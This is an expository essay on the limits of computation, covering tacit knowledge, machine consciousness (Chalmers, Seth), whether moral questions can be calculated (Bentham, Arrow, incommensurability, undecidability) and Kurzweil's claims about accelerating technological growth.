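The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell," and he called such knowledge tacit. For example, people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. In another of his examples, a cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars to the left, and physics gives a formula for how sharply to turn at each speed and angle of lean. Most cyclists have never seen the formula, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

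The argument led to a testable prediction. According to Lowney's *The Rise of the Machine* (2026), Dreyfus claimed that computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on human skills that nobody can lay out as explicit instructions. The sociologist Harry Collins also thought that computers would never drive, but his reason was that driving requires "collective" tacit knowledge, which people acquire by living in a society. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several large cities.

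In *Turing's Mistake* (dated 2027 but published in 2026), the computer scientist Peter Denning nevertheless restates the case. According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he thinks that five kinds of tacit knowledge elude machine learning: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. He calls the obstacle "the representation problem". Computers can work only on what somebody has encoded in a physical form, and he holds that tacit knowledge can't be encoded. One of his examples is a virtuoso violinist who can't describe to a pupil how to play beautifully. Another is Cyc, a project that compiled 25 million entries of common-sense facts over 40 years without giving computers the common sense that experts rely on.

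Cyc is good evidence that people can't write common sense down, but a neural network can acquire skills without anyone writing them down. To train one to recognise faces, engineers give it pairs of photographs, check whether it correctly judges if they show the same person, and adjust millions of numbers slightly to reduce its errors. After enough repetitions, it can match new faces. Polanyi used face recognition as an example of tacit knowledge, and the engineers can't state the rule the network uses, just as he couldn't state how he recognised a face.

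Yet the trained network is still a program. It multiplies and adds numbers in exact steps that Turing's clerk could follow with enough paper. So a skill can be computable even if no one can put it into words. Denning comes close to conceding this when he predicts that neural networks will develop a tacit knowledge of their own that people can't read. If computers can hold tacit knowledge, human knowledge can't be beyond them merely because it is tacit. Denning also expects that language models will never meet the aim of the Turing test, but Highfield, a sceptic about machine minds, thinks they appear to have passed it already.

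Dreyfus was right about handwritten rules, and Chalmers points out that he allowed for a brain that is mechanical but works in some other way, as neural networks do. In later work Dreyfus worried that a network without human needs and a human body would generalise from its examples in ways that make no sense to people. This does happen. In 2016 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and two colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, and it learned to detect snow. More varied photographs would correct that mistake, so such cases are a reason to expect strange errors but not proof of a permanent barrier.

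Bodies matter most for skills that leave little written record, such as feeling when a screw is about to strip its thread. A model trained only on text has almost nothing to learn this from. A robot with a sense of touch could learn it, but would need to practice on many screws.

### Why experience seems harder than skill

A system's behaviour shows what it can do, but may not show whether it experiences anything. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a widely used definition of consciousness in 1974: a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. The neuroscientist Anil Seth adopts this definition in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) and distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which he defines by what a system can do.

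Many philosophers think computation leaves out experience, because an algorithm specifies only what a system does. An engineer could fully describe the function of pain, which is to register damage, make a person pull their hand off a stove and make them more careful next time. But the description doesn't seem to explain why pain hurts. A robot could perform the same function, and we can imagine it feeling nothing. Leibniz, despite his hopes for calculation, made an early version of this argument in 1714. He imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts pushing one another, with nothing that explained a perception.

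Computationalists reply that being in pain is just having an internal state that does this job. They think something seems to be missing only because we understand brains so poorly. Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who favoured neural networks over Schank's kind of program, responded to Searle's room with a related comparison. They imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to be visible. The comparison is a good reason to distrust intuitions about slow machines made of paper or pipes. It does not explain why anything hurts, and no computationalist has yet given an explanation that most philosophers accept.

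### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers agrees that experience is very hard to explain, but he argues that a system organised in the same way as a brain would have it, whatever the system was made of. In his argument, which he set out most fully in the 1990s, he imagines a series of operations.

1. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron did, and just as fast. The rest of your brain carries on as before.
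2. They repeat this until you have only chips. At every stage you behave as you would have done anyway, including when somebody asks how you feel.
3. Suppose that the brain made of chips has no experiences. Then at some point your experience either vanished suddenly or faded away.
4. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron out of some 86 billion made the difference between a full inner life and none.
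5. If it faded, then halfway through you looked at a bright red apple, had only a faint pink experience, and sincerely insisted that you saw bright red. You were rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything you were experiencing.
6. Both outcomes are implausible, so the brain made of chips probably has experiences like yours.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had used a similar story against Searle in 1980. Pylyshyn wrote that, on Searle's view, you would keep speaking as before but would eventually "stop meaning anything by it". Searle was willing to accept such outcomes, and later described a patient who feels himself going blind while his own voice, outside his control, reports that he can see perfectly well. That version is hard to reconcile with step 1, because the patient notices a change although his brain's signals have not changed. A patient who notices nothing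 is harder to rule out. Chalmers finds such a patient implausible but has not shown that one is impossible.

The argument is also limited to machines organised like a brain, because chips wired to living neurons have to match the neurons' connections and timing. A language model could be quite different from a brain in the ways that matter.

### The biological alternative

Seth doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He made the case to a wider audience in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, which won the 2025 Berggruen Prize for an essay in English. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* quotes the essay's claim that consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation".

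One of Seth's reasons, that neurons do more than pass signals to one another, would undermine the first step of the neuron replacement argument if correct. Neurons also produce continuous electromagnetic fields, release chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue, and interact with the body's metabolism. Their timing matters too, whereas a Turing machine's output doesn't depend on how long each step takes. A replacement that did all of this might have to be a living cell or something very similar.

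Seth grants that digital computers can approximate continuous and random processes, though generally not exactly. It is unclear why the inexactness would matter, since brains are noisy and people stay conscious through constant small disturbances. His appeal to metabolism is stronger because it doesn't depend on precision. A simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive, just as simulated rain doesn't make anyone wet, so if experience depends on being alive, even a perfect simulation would lack it. But the evidence that experience depends on being alive is weak. Every creature known to be conscious is alive, but every one is also made of carbon compounds, and Seth doesn't think carbon is essential to consciousness.

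He also thinks psychological biases make conscious AI seem more likely than it is. In humans, language and intelligence come with consciousness, so people expect the same in machines. He cites excitement about Kurzweil's singularity and the wish to escape death by uploading as further influences. These biases are a reason to distrust the feeling that a fluent chatbot must be conscious, but they don't affect the arguments of Chalmers and other philosophers.

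The commentaries on Seth's paper disagree about how much his biological account of consciousness rules out. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth was probably wrong to rely on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living things, in which case engineers might be able to build them into a nonliving machine. *Diverse Intelligence* goes further, citing hybrids of evolved and engineered material to conclude that people are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what a conscious being could be made of.

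Highfield reports a 2026 theory from a team at MIT that attributes thought to analogue computation, carried out by brain waves that interfere with one another. If the team is right, brains compute, but not in the way that digital computers do. A digital computer could simulate the waves, and philosophers would then have to ask whether the simulation was thinking or only modelling thought, as a simulated storm models rain without making anything wet.

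Seth says nobody can currently settle the question of machine consciousness, because researchers don't agree on the minimum that consciousness requires. He does not rule out conscious machines, and he thinks they become more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

### Solving problems without experiencing anything

The singularity thesis depends on machines that can solve problems, and most of these arguments are compatible with such machines. Searle's room gives perfect answers, and Seth's doubts are about machine consciousness rather than intelligence. Chalmers sets Searle's objection aside by defining intelligence entirely in terms of behaviour, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. A medical cure would work even if the machine that found it understood nothing. Dreyfus and Denning expect machines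 to fail at certain tasks, so a machine that succeeded at those tasks would prove them wrong.

Kurzweil's merger of people with computers is more vulnerable to these arguments. If Searle or Seth is right, a merged person's experience might depend entirely on the biological part that remained, and a copy running on a computer might have no experience at all. Friends couldn't find out by asking, because an accurate copy would give the same answers as the original. Nobody has settled the philosophical argument, so anyone who chose to replace their brain with a computer would risk losing all experience. Even a conscious copy might not be the same person.

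The arguments also bear on questions people ask in order to understand something. A woman who wonders why her parents' marriage failed wants to understand it herself, so a right answer stored in a machine is not enough. People learn from textbooks, which understand nothing, so a machine without understanding might still explain things very well. Searle's conclusion would matter more if people left such questions entirely to machines, because there might then be correct answers that nobody understood.

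## Whether questions of value can be calculated

A machine with no understanding could still calculate how many years of life a new drug would add and what it would cost. Whether a government should buy the drug or build schools is a question of value. The broadest claims about the singularity extend to such questions. Kurzweil expects information technologies to include moral intelligence, and Leibniz hoped that his calculations would end disputes about morals. Calculation can settle these questions only if there are numbers to calculate with and an answer to find.

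### Bentham's arithmetic

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed a way to turn ethics into arithmetic. In *Value of a Lot of Pleasure or Pain, How to Be Measured*, a chapter of a book he published in 1789, he took pleasure and the avoidance of pain as the lawmaker's aims and listed seven things that affect how much a pleasure or pain counts. The first four are its intensity, its duration, its certainty and how soon it comes. The next two are the chance that it leads to more of the same and the chance that it does not lead to the opposite. The seventh is the number of people who feel it. To judge an act, a lawmaker adds up the pleasures it will bring one person, subtracts the pains, does the same for everyone else and adds the results.

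Suppose a town council is deciding whether to allow an outdoor concert, and there is a 90% chance of dry weather. Bentham gave no formula for combining intensity, duration and certainty, but the obvious one is to multiply them.

| | People | Intensity | Hours | Chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience's pleasure | 500 | 6 | 3 | 0.9 | +8,100 |
| Audience's tiredness next day | 500 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | −1,000 |
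| Neighbours' annoyance | 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 0.9 | −5,400 |

The balance is +1,700, so the council should allow the concert. But if the neighbours' annoyance rates 3 instead of 2, the balance is −1,000 and the council should forbid it.

The sum depends on several assumptions. Someone must have measured feelings on a scale where 6 is three times as strong as 2, and one person's 6 must be as strong as another's. An hour of strong pleasure must be worth exactly as much as some number of hours of mild pleasure. Only pleasure and pain can count, so if the council promised the neighbours a quiet summer, the promise has no weight of its own.

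Bentham saw part of the difficulty. He observed that people who value land consider how long they will have it, how certain they are to get it and how soon, but never how intense the owner's pleasures will be, because that depends on what the owner does with it. The answer to the concert sum depends on that intensity. He also did not expect anyone to do the whole calculation before every moral judgement, but recommended keeping it in view as a standard. A computer could do the adding for an entire country and forecast the consequences far better than Bentham could, but it would need the same inputs.

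### From "is" to "ought"

A brain scanner may one day measure annoyance exactly, and the council might then know for certain that the concert would cause more pain than pleasure. To conclude that it ought to forbid the concert, the council would also need the premise that councils ought to prevent whatever causes more pain than pleasure, and no scan could establish that.

In 1740, the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals begin with statements about what is the case and then slide into statements about what ought to be, without explaining how they got there. The usual lesson is that purely factual premises never imply a conclusion about what anybody ought to do. More computing does not help, because it yields only more facts or their consequences. A proof checker could confirm that a moral conclusion follows from its premises, but at least one premise would have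 to be about values. Similarly, if a mathematician's axioms leave a statement undecided, further deduction from the same axioms will never settle it.

Some philosophers think the gap between facts and values can be crossed. John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars," it follows that he has made a promise, has placed himself under an obligation, and ought to pay. Critics replied that the argument works only for people who already accept that promises are binding. Other philosophers hold that for an action to be right is for it to produce the most happiness, just as for something to be water is for it to be H₂O. Rightness would then be a natural fact that a computer might calculate. But chemists discovered what water is by experiment, and it is hard to see what experiment could show that rightness consists in producing the most happiness and not, say,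 in fairness.

Computers can still do a lot despite the gap. Two ministers may both want to save as many years of life as possible and disagree only about which drug would do that. Data and statistics can settle that disagreement.

### Options that cannot be ranked

Even someone who knows what she values may find that her values do not rank her options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. The two careers seem to be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The argument for this is that a slight improvement to one career would not make it better than the other, as it would if the two were equally good.

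1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. If the two were equally good, anything better than the legal career would also be better than the musical career.
3. The same legal career with slightly higher pay is better than the original legal career.
4. But it is not better than the musical career. A small rise in pay does not settle the choice.
5. So the two careers are not equally good either.

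If the argument is correct, numbers cannot represent how good the careers are, because any two numbers are equal or one is larger, while the careers are not equally good and neither is better.

Law and music have no common unit, but that alone would not prevent people from ranking them. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Chang gives the example of someone who could spend a bonus on a car or donate it to Oxfam. No unit measures both, but the donation might still be morally better. The lack of a unit does undermine sums like Bentham's, and Chang thinks it reduces cost-benefit analysis to a crude rule of thumb at best.

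Some philosophers think that the careers in the example do have a ranking and the chooser doesn't know enough to see it. If so, a better-informed machine could work it out. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) rejects this explanation with a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang argues that the choice would have been just as hard even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer.

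The philosopher John Broome thinks "better than" is vague, like "bald". Counting a man's hairs does not settle whether he is bald if he is a borderline case, and more calculation would not settle which of two careers is better in a borderline case. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, called being "on a par". She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and Chang thinks one small step can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. This argument is uncomfortably similar to the old puzzle which concludes that nobody is bald because removing one hair never makes a man bald.

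None of this makes the question about careers uncomputable. If neither career is better, "neither" is the right answer, and a program can print it. Wang objects that current AI agents are not built to give that answer. A self-driving car typically scores each possible path with a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and takes the best-scoring path. Engineers choose the weights by trying out scenarios, and nobody claims they are a considered judgement about who should bear which risks. The main alternative is to list every option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. But this method can fail to rank preventing a genocide above eating a piece of cake, because the cake is better in one respect, taste.

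One of Wang's examples shows a sensible division of labour between computers and people. Researchers used records of American liver transplants to simulate hundreds of rules for sharing out donated livers. Sending livers further gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but the livers deteriorate on the way. The computer identified the rules that were worse than some other rule in every respect, and the researchers left policymakers to choose among the rest.

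A machine could also hand hard choices back to people, as Chang recommends in *Human in the Loop!*. She argues that tossing a coin is never a proper way to settle such a choice. That seems right for Sartre's student but too strict for Wang's example of a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. A series of arbitrary choices can also lead to a worse outcome. A program that treats any move between incommensurable options as acceptable could swap the better-paid legal career for the musical one, and then the musical one for the original, lower-paid legal career.

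In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, Chang argues that people should choose by "commitment". On her view, someone who commits to music creates a new reason to be a musician. If Chang is right, no calculation made before the commitment could have discovered that reason. A good enough program might predict the commitment, but its prediction would not make music the right choice.

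### Combining people's rankings

Even if each person can rank every option, a group as a whole may have no ranking. Suppose three ministers are deciding whether to spend a billion on medicine, schools or housing.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Medicine | Schools | Housing |
| Ben | Schools | Housing | Medicine |
| Cem | Housing | Medicine | Schools |

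Among three ministers, Ana and Cem prefer medicine to schools, and Ana and Ben prefer schools to housing. The group therefore seems to prefer medicine to housing, but Ben and Cem prefer housing to medicine. Whatever the ministers choose, a majority would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785.

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

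- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, the group ranking agrees.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group ranking always follows.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting between pairs fails the second.

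This is a limit of logic, not of computers. With finitely many voters, no procedure meets Arrow's conditions, so even an infinitely powerful machine could not find one. Turing's theorem, by contrast, concerns questions that have right answers which no algorithm can always find. *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) puts Arrow's theorem and Gödel's in the same mathematical terms and traces both to paradoxes of self-reference. This common structure does not mean that the ministers' problem has a hidden solution. The paper also cites a result about computability. With infinitely many voters, some procedures meet Arrow's conditions, but H. Reiju Mihara proved that none is computable. Real electorates are finite, so this has no practical effect.

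People can escape Arrow's theorem by giving up one of his conditions. Under the Borda count, each voter gives the most points to their first choice, fewer to their second and so on. This violates the last condition, and it lets voters help a favourite by ranking its closest rival last. It also produces a three-way tie from the three ministers' rankings. Majority voting never produces a cycle if an odd number of voters disagree only about how much to spend and each likes a budget less the further it is from their ideal. Voters can also grade the options "good", "acceptable" or "poor" instead of ranking them, and the option with the highest median grade wins. That method meets versions of all five conditions, though it is fair only if voters mean roughly the same thing by "good".

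Bentham's sum would also avoid cycles, since totals can always be ranked. Arrow did not use it because, in his words, "it seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. Many economists and philosophers disagree, because people make rough comparisons like this all the time, as when a parent decides which child needs help more. All these methods are easy to compute, but the ministers need a reason to choose one over another, and that is also a question of value.

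### Judgement without rules

Arrow and Bentham both looked for a general rule. Some philosophers doubt that good moral judgement follows rules at all. John McDowell wrote that people know what to do "not by applying universal principles, but by being a certain kind of person". Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of this view, argues that any reason can change with context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates this with the fact that a remark would be funny, which may be a reason to make it at a dinner, a reason not to make it at a funeral, and no reason either way in a safety announcement. Levine gives an example against Bentham in *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*. Pleasure is often good, but if somebody enjoys watching another person suffer, the pleasure makes things worse even if the sufferer never knows.

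Defenders of principles reply that a rule can take context into account. Immanuel Kant, for example, arguably held a conditional rule that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only when the act is otherwise permissible. Defenders also note that grammar has rules, even though people can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks.

According to one version of moral particularism, no finite set of principles accounts for all moral truths. This alone does not show that ethics is beyond any algorithm, because a finite program can give infinitely many right answers, as a short program for multiplication does. The philosopher Selim Berker thinks particularists such as Jonathan Dancy must also accept a stronger claim, that nothing finite could express how the reasons in each case combine into a verdict. If that is true over infinitely many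 possible cases, no program gets them all right.

But people have finite brains and learn from a finite number of examples. If thinking is computation, people can't get all the cases right either. A wise person is perhaps reliable only in situations fairly similar to those she has met, and a program might manage that too. A program could have a skill that nobody can write down, as with cycling and recognising faces. Tests are needed to find out whether present systems can judge wisely.

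Relying on a judge who can't state any rules raises a practical worry, though. *Ethics without Principles*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Dancy's book of that title, reports his view that we can trust most people to act rightly without giving them principles to follow. That trust comes from long experience of other people. Nobody has similar experience of machines, so their owners have more reason to want explicit rules, even crude ones.

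### What undecidability proves about machine ethics

Several researchers have tried to show with mathematical rigour that machines can't always act well. The most developed attempt is by Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They start from the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from one group of people to another. That case may have no right choice, and in their next two versions the bystander lacks information. They wanted a case in which there is a right choice and a machine has all the information but still can't always determine what to do.

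In the final version of the example, an engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch. She may have hidden something in it that would one day send a train onto a track where people are working. A robot with the complete code and unlimited time should release her if the code is harmless and keep her in custody if it is not. No algorithm can make this decision correctly for every possible piece of software.

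1. Take any program P, with its input, and ask whether it ever stops.
2. Write switch software that receives a string of signals and runs P for as many steps as there are signals. It sends a train towards the workers only if P stops within that time.
3. This software always finishes quickly. But there is some string of signals that makes it kill the workers if, and only if, P eventually stops.
4. A robot that always judged such software correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

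In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues argued that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people.

The proof is sound, but it concerns software rather than morality. Englert and colleagues assume that harmless engineers should go free and dangerous ones should not, and they prove only that the robot can't always work out a certain fact about the code. They make no claim about whether a human guard would do better, and they accept that the cases in which a robot must fail might be rare and artificial. A real switch also wears out after a limited number of signals, which makes the question computable, though perhaps not tractable.

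They conclude that their work supports a ban on autonomous weapons. There may be good reasons for a ban, but this theorem is a weak one, because soldiers can't solve the halting problem either. A better proposal of theirs is to require manufacturers to supply a computer-checkable proof that their software does what it should, so that regulators can reject any software without one. They also foresaw that a government might misuse their theorem to excuse a massacre as a mathematically unavoidable error.

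### Decisions that machines should not make

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, raised a different objection in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), arguing that computers should not do certain things even if they can. He granted that a computer could make psychiatric and judicial decisions, but he called it obscene to substitute a computer for a person in any task that involves respect, understanding and love between people. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. It disturbed him that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped such programs could treat patients.

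One of his reasons was that computers do not share human experience and so cannot be wise about human problems. Another was that using them can obscure who is responsible for a decision. He thought the American military's use of computers in the Vietnam War had allowed officers to act as though nobody had chosen the targets.

The second reason does not depend on what machines can do. A prisoner may want to be sentenced by somebody who can be ashamed of an unjust sentence, and greater accuracy would not give him that. But if a machine wrongly jailed half as many people as human judges do, keeping the judges would mean jailing more innocent people so that a human could decide. Weizenbaum's position needs an account of when that would be justified. Chang thinks it is too late for a general prohibition, because banks' programs already decide who gets a mortgage and social media companies' programs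 decide what news people read.

### Finding, constructing or doing without moral truth

A defender of the premise can fairly point out that most of these obstacles face people as well as machines. Arrow's theorem applies to parliaments, and the dilemma Sartre described was a human student's. These shared obstacles are therefore poor reasons for preferring human decisions to a machine's. They still count against the claim that computation can settle every question of value, because that claim is false if some of those questions can't be settled at all.

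A bolder defence is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks. If there are moral truths, better reasoners might find them, as machines found the proofs of 2026. Many intelligent people once defended slavery and almost nobody does now, which realists can cite as a case of people reaching a moral truth by reasoning. But ethics, unlike mathematics, has no equivalent of Lean, which can check a proof that no human has read. If a superintelligent machine produced the conclusion that eating meat was as bad as murder, people would have to decide whether this was a discovery or an error.

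Greater intelligence might not lead machines towards moral truth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Kant, by contrast, thought that reason commits every rational being to morality, in which case a sufficiently rational machine would be moral. Chalmers notes that whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad depends on how intelligence and value are related. Realism also does not guarantee that options can be ranked, since it might be true that neither of Raz's careers is better.

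Other philosophers look for a procedure instead of a truth. In 1971 John Rawls described one called "reflective equilibrium". For example, someone who believes that lying is always wrong, but also that she should lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, has to give up one of these beliefs. She keeps adjusting her principles and her judgements about cases until they agree. A computer could be very good at finding the conflicts, but the method does not specify which belief to give up, and two careful people who start from different convictions may end with different ones.

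Idealised-preference proposals come closer to a calculation. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligent machine should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. This replaces a question about what is good with a prediction about what people would want in certain conditions, which a computer can attempt. But somebody still has to choose the conditions. A person who hears the arguments for a religion before the arguments against it may end up wanting different things from one who hears them in the reverse order. If people's idealised wishes conflict, Arrow's theorem applies to them just as it does to ordinary wishes. Yudkowsky's answer was that the machine should act only where the wishes agree, which is safe but might leave it unable to decide much of the ministers' budget. Hume's gap also remains,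 because a person may ask why she should do what an idealised version of herself would want.

There may be no moral facts. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral claims try to describe objective values and that no such values exist. On his view, there are no objective moral answers for computation to miss. This preserves the claim that all significant questions are computable only by excluding ethics from the questions that have answers. Ministers with a billion to spend must still choose what to spend it on, and learning that no choice is objectively right does not settle what they should do.

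### After the practical problems

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would be worth doing if machines cured ageing and ended poverty, and people managed to keep them safe. Losing paid work is the smaller part of the problem, because most leisure activities also serve a purpose that machines could serve better. People exercise partly to stay healthy, but a pill might do that. They study to learn things that a device could put into their heads, and a robot might be a more patient parent than they are.

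Bostrom thinks a great deal would remain. People could still enjoy themselves and appreciate beauty. They could also adopt goals for the sake of pursuing them, as golfers do when they insist on using clubs to get a ball into a hole. Chess has become more popular since computers began to beat the champions, which supports his view. But people can drop a game without letting anybody down, and many people value their work because others depend on it.

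His better answer is that some purposes require a particular person's own effort. Traditions, friendships and other people's wishes can all create such purposes. If a mother has promised her daughter that she will play the clarinet at the daughter's wedding, a machine that plays better can't keep the promise for her.

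## What the historical record says about acceleration

People will face Bostrom's question about purpose only if such machines arrive. Most predictions that they will arrive soon extrapolate from past technological growth. The record of that growth is strong for computing and patchy for other technologies, and it does not yet show an acceleration in the economy as a whole.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

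Kurzweil argues that technology improves exponentially because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, and he calls this the law of accelerating returns. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, as when computers double in speed every two years. Any one technique eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expects another to replace it. Engineers made calculating machines from gears, then relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and chips, and progress continued through each change.

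Ray Kurzweil's main evidence for acceleration is a chart of how many calculations per second a thousand dollars has bought since 1900. By his estimate, computing speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the end of the century. The economist William Nordhaus compiled similar data and calculated in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2012. In earlier work he had found a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War, which fits the invention of electronic computers better than it fits a law operating steadily since 1900.

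Kurzweil has many other charts, including ones for memory chips, hard drives and internet hosts. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, a post on LessWrong, argues that he seems to have cherry-picked them. Readers who replied listed transport, nuclear power, crop yields, drug discovery and construction costs as counterexamples. The speed record for a crewed jet aircraft, for instance, dates from 1976. In a 2005 review that he reposted as *The Singularity has been postponed*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) recalls waiting six weeks for Kurzweil's book to reach him from America. His great-grandfather would have waited about as long for a steamship, although Quiggin could download shelves of books in minutes.

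Some of the counterexamples are unfair. Cars have become much safer, though not much faster, and Concorde disappeared for financial rather than technical reasons. DNA sequencing has improved even faster than chips. Still, there are enough counterexamples to show that exponential improvement is not a general law of technology. A defender of the singularity thesis can accept this and argue that only computing has to improve, because intelligent machines will then improve everything else. But then the charts support only the first step of the thesis, the improvement in computing.

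Another of Kurzweil's charts shows milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, with ever shorter gaps between them. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls him a master of such plots but repeats a warning from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, which can skew the choice of milestones. A historian in 1900 could have drawn a similar chart, with the railway, telegraph and telephone crowded together at the end.

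### Kurzweil's dated predictions

Kurzweil has dated many of his predictions, so people can check them. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of them, or 86%, to be entirely or essentially correct.

Other people have rated Kurzweil's predictions lower. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked volunteers to assess predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Their verdicts on the predictions for 2009 were split roughly evenly between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought was pretty good for ten-year forecasts. For 2019, 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements and judged more than half of them clearly false. Kurzweil correctly predicted that people would carry computers with wireless connections, but he was wrong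 that they would dictate most text by 2009 and rarely use paper books by 2019. According to the LessWrong review, *The Singularity Is Near* largely ignores psychology and politics, and the same omission may explain these misses.

Kurzweil's forecast for solar power shows how a small error in a growth rate becomes a large error in a prediction. In 2011 he said that solar would meet the world's energy needs within 16 years, assuming that output would keep doubling every two years and so grow 256-fold. Output grew about thirtyfold by 2024, doubling roughly every two years and seven months. At that pace, it would grow only about 70-fold in 16 years. In 2024 solar supplied around 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of the energy people use. A forecast of linear growth would have been much further off than Kurzweil's.

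Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and he may turn out to be closer than more cautious writers such as Chalmers, who wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

### Growth that reaches infinity

Exponential growth can be very fast, but it never becomes infinite. A literal singularity needs a growth rate that rises as the quantity rises. Let x be the level of some technology, starting at 1. If it grows by a steady 5% a year, then dx/dt = kx with k = 0.05, where dx/dt is how fast x is increasing. If the growth rate is instead 5% when x is 1, 10% when x is 2, and so on, then dx/dt = kx², and the solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.05t), where t is the number of years. As t approaches 20, the denominator approaches zero and x grows without limit.

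| Years | Steady 5% growth | Growth rate rises with x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.70 | 200 |
| 20 | 2.72 | infinite |

In the last column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the speed explosion Chalmers describes. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

No physical quantity can follow this equation all the way to year 20, because anything people can build uses matter and energy, and only a finite amount of either is within reach by any given date. Well before then, something runs short and the equation stops describing what happens. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the world's population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. When that day came, a little over eight billion people were alive. The population's growth rate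 had peaked in the 1960s and then fallen as people had fewer children. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses this case to show that rapid growth often slows down, so a defender of the singularity thesis has to explain why growth in machine intelligence would continue.

Global economic growth accelerated for a long time, but it has not accelerated since about 1970. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* reports that output doubled about every 900 years over most of the past 7,000 years. After the Industrial Revolution, it came to double about every 15 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that another jump of that size could make output double every month or even every week. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to some 12,000 years of economic history, and in his central projection, output became infinite in 2047.

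A common explanation for both facts is population. For most of history, larger populations had more ideas, those ideas increased food production, and more food supported more people. The loop broke when richer parents chose to have fewer children. Machines might restore it, because extra output can be used to build more machines, even though it no longer leads to more children in rich countries. Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, even if machines did no research.

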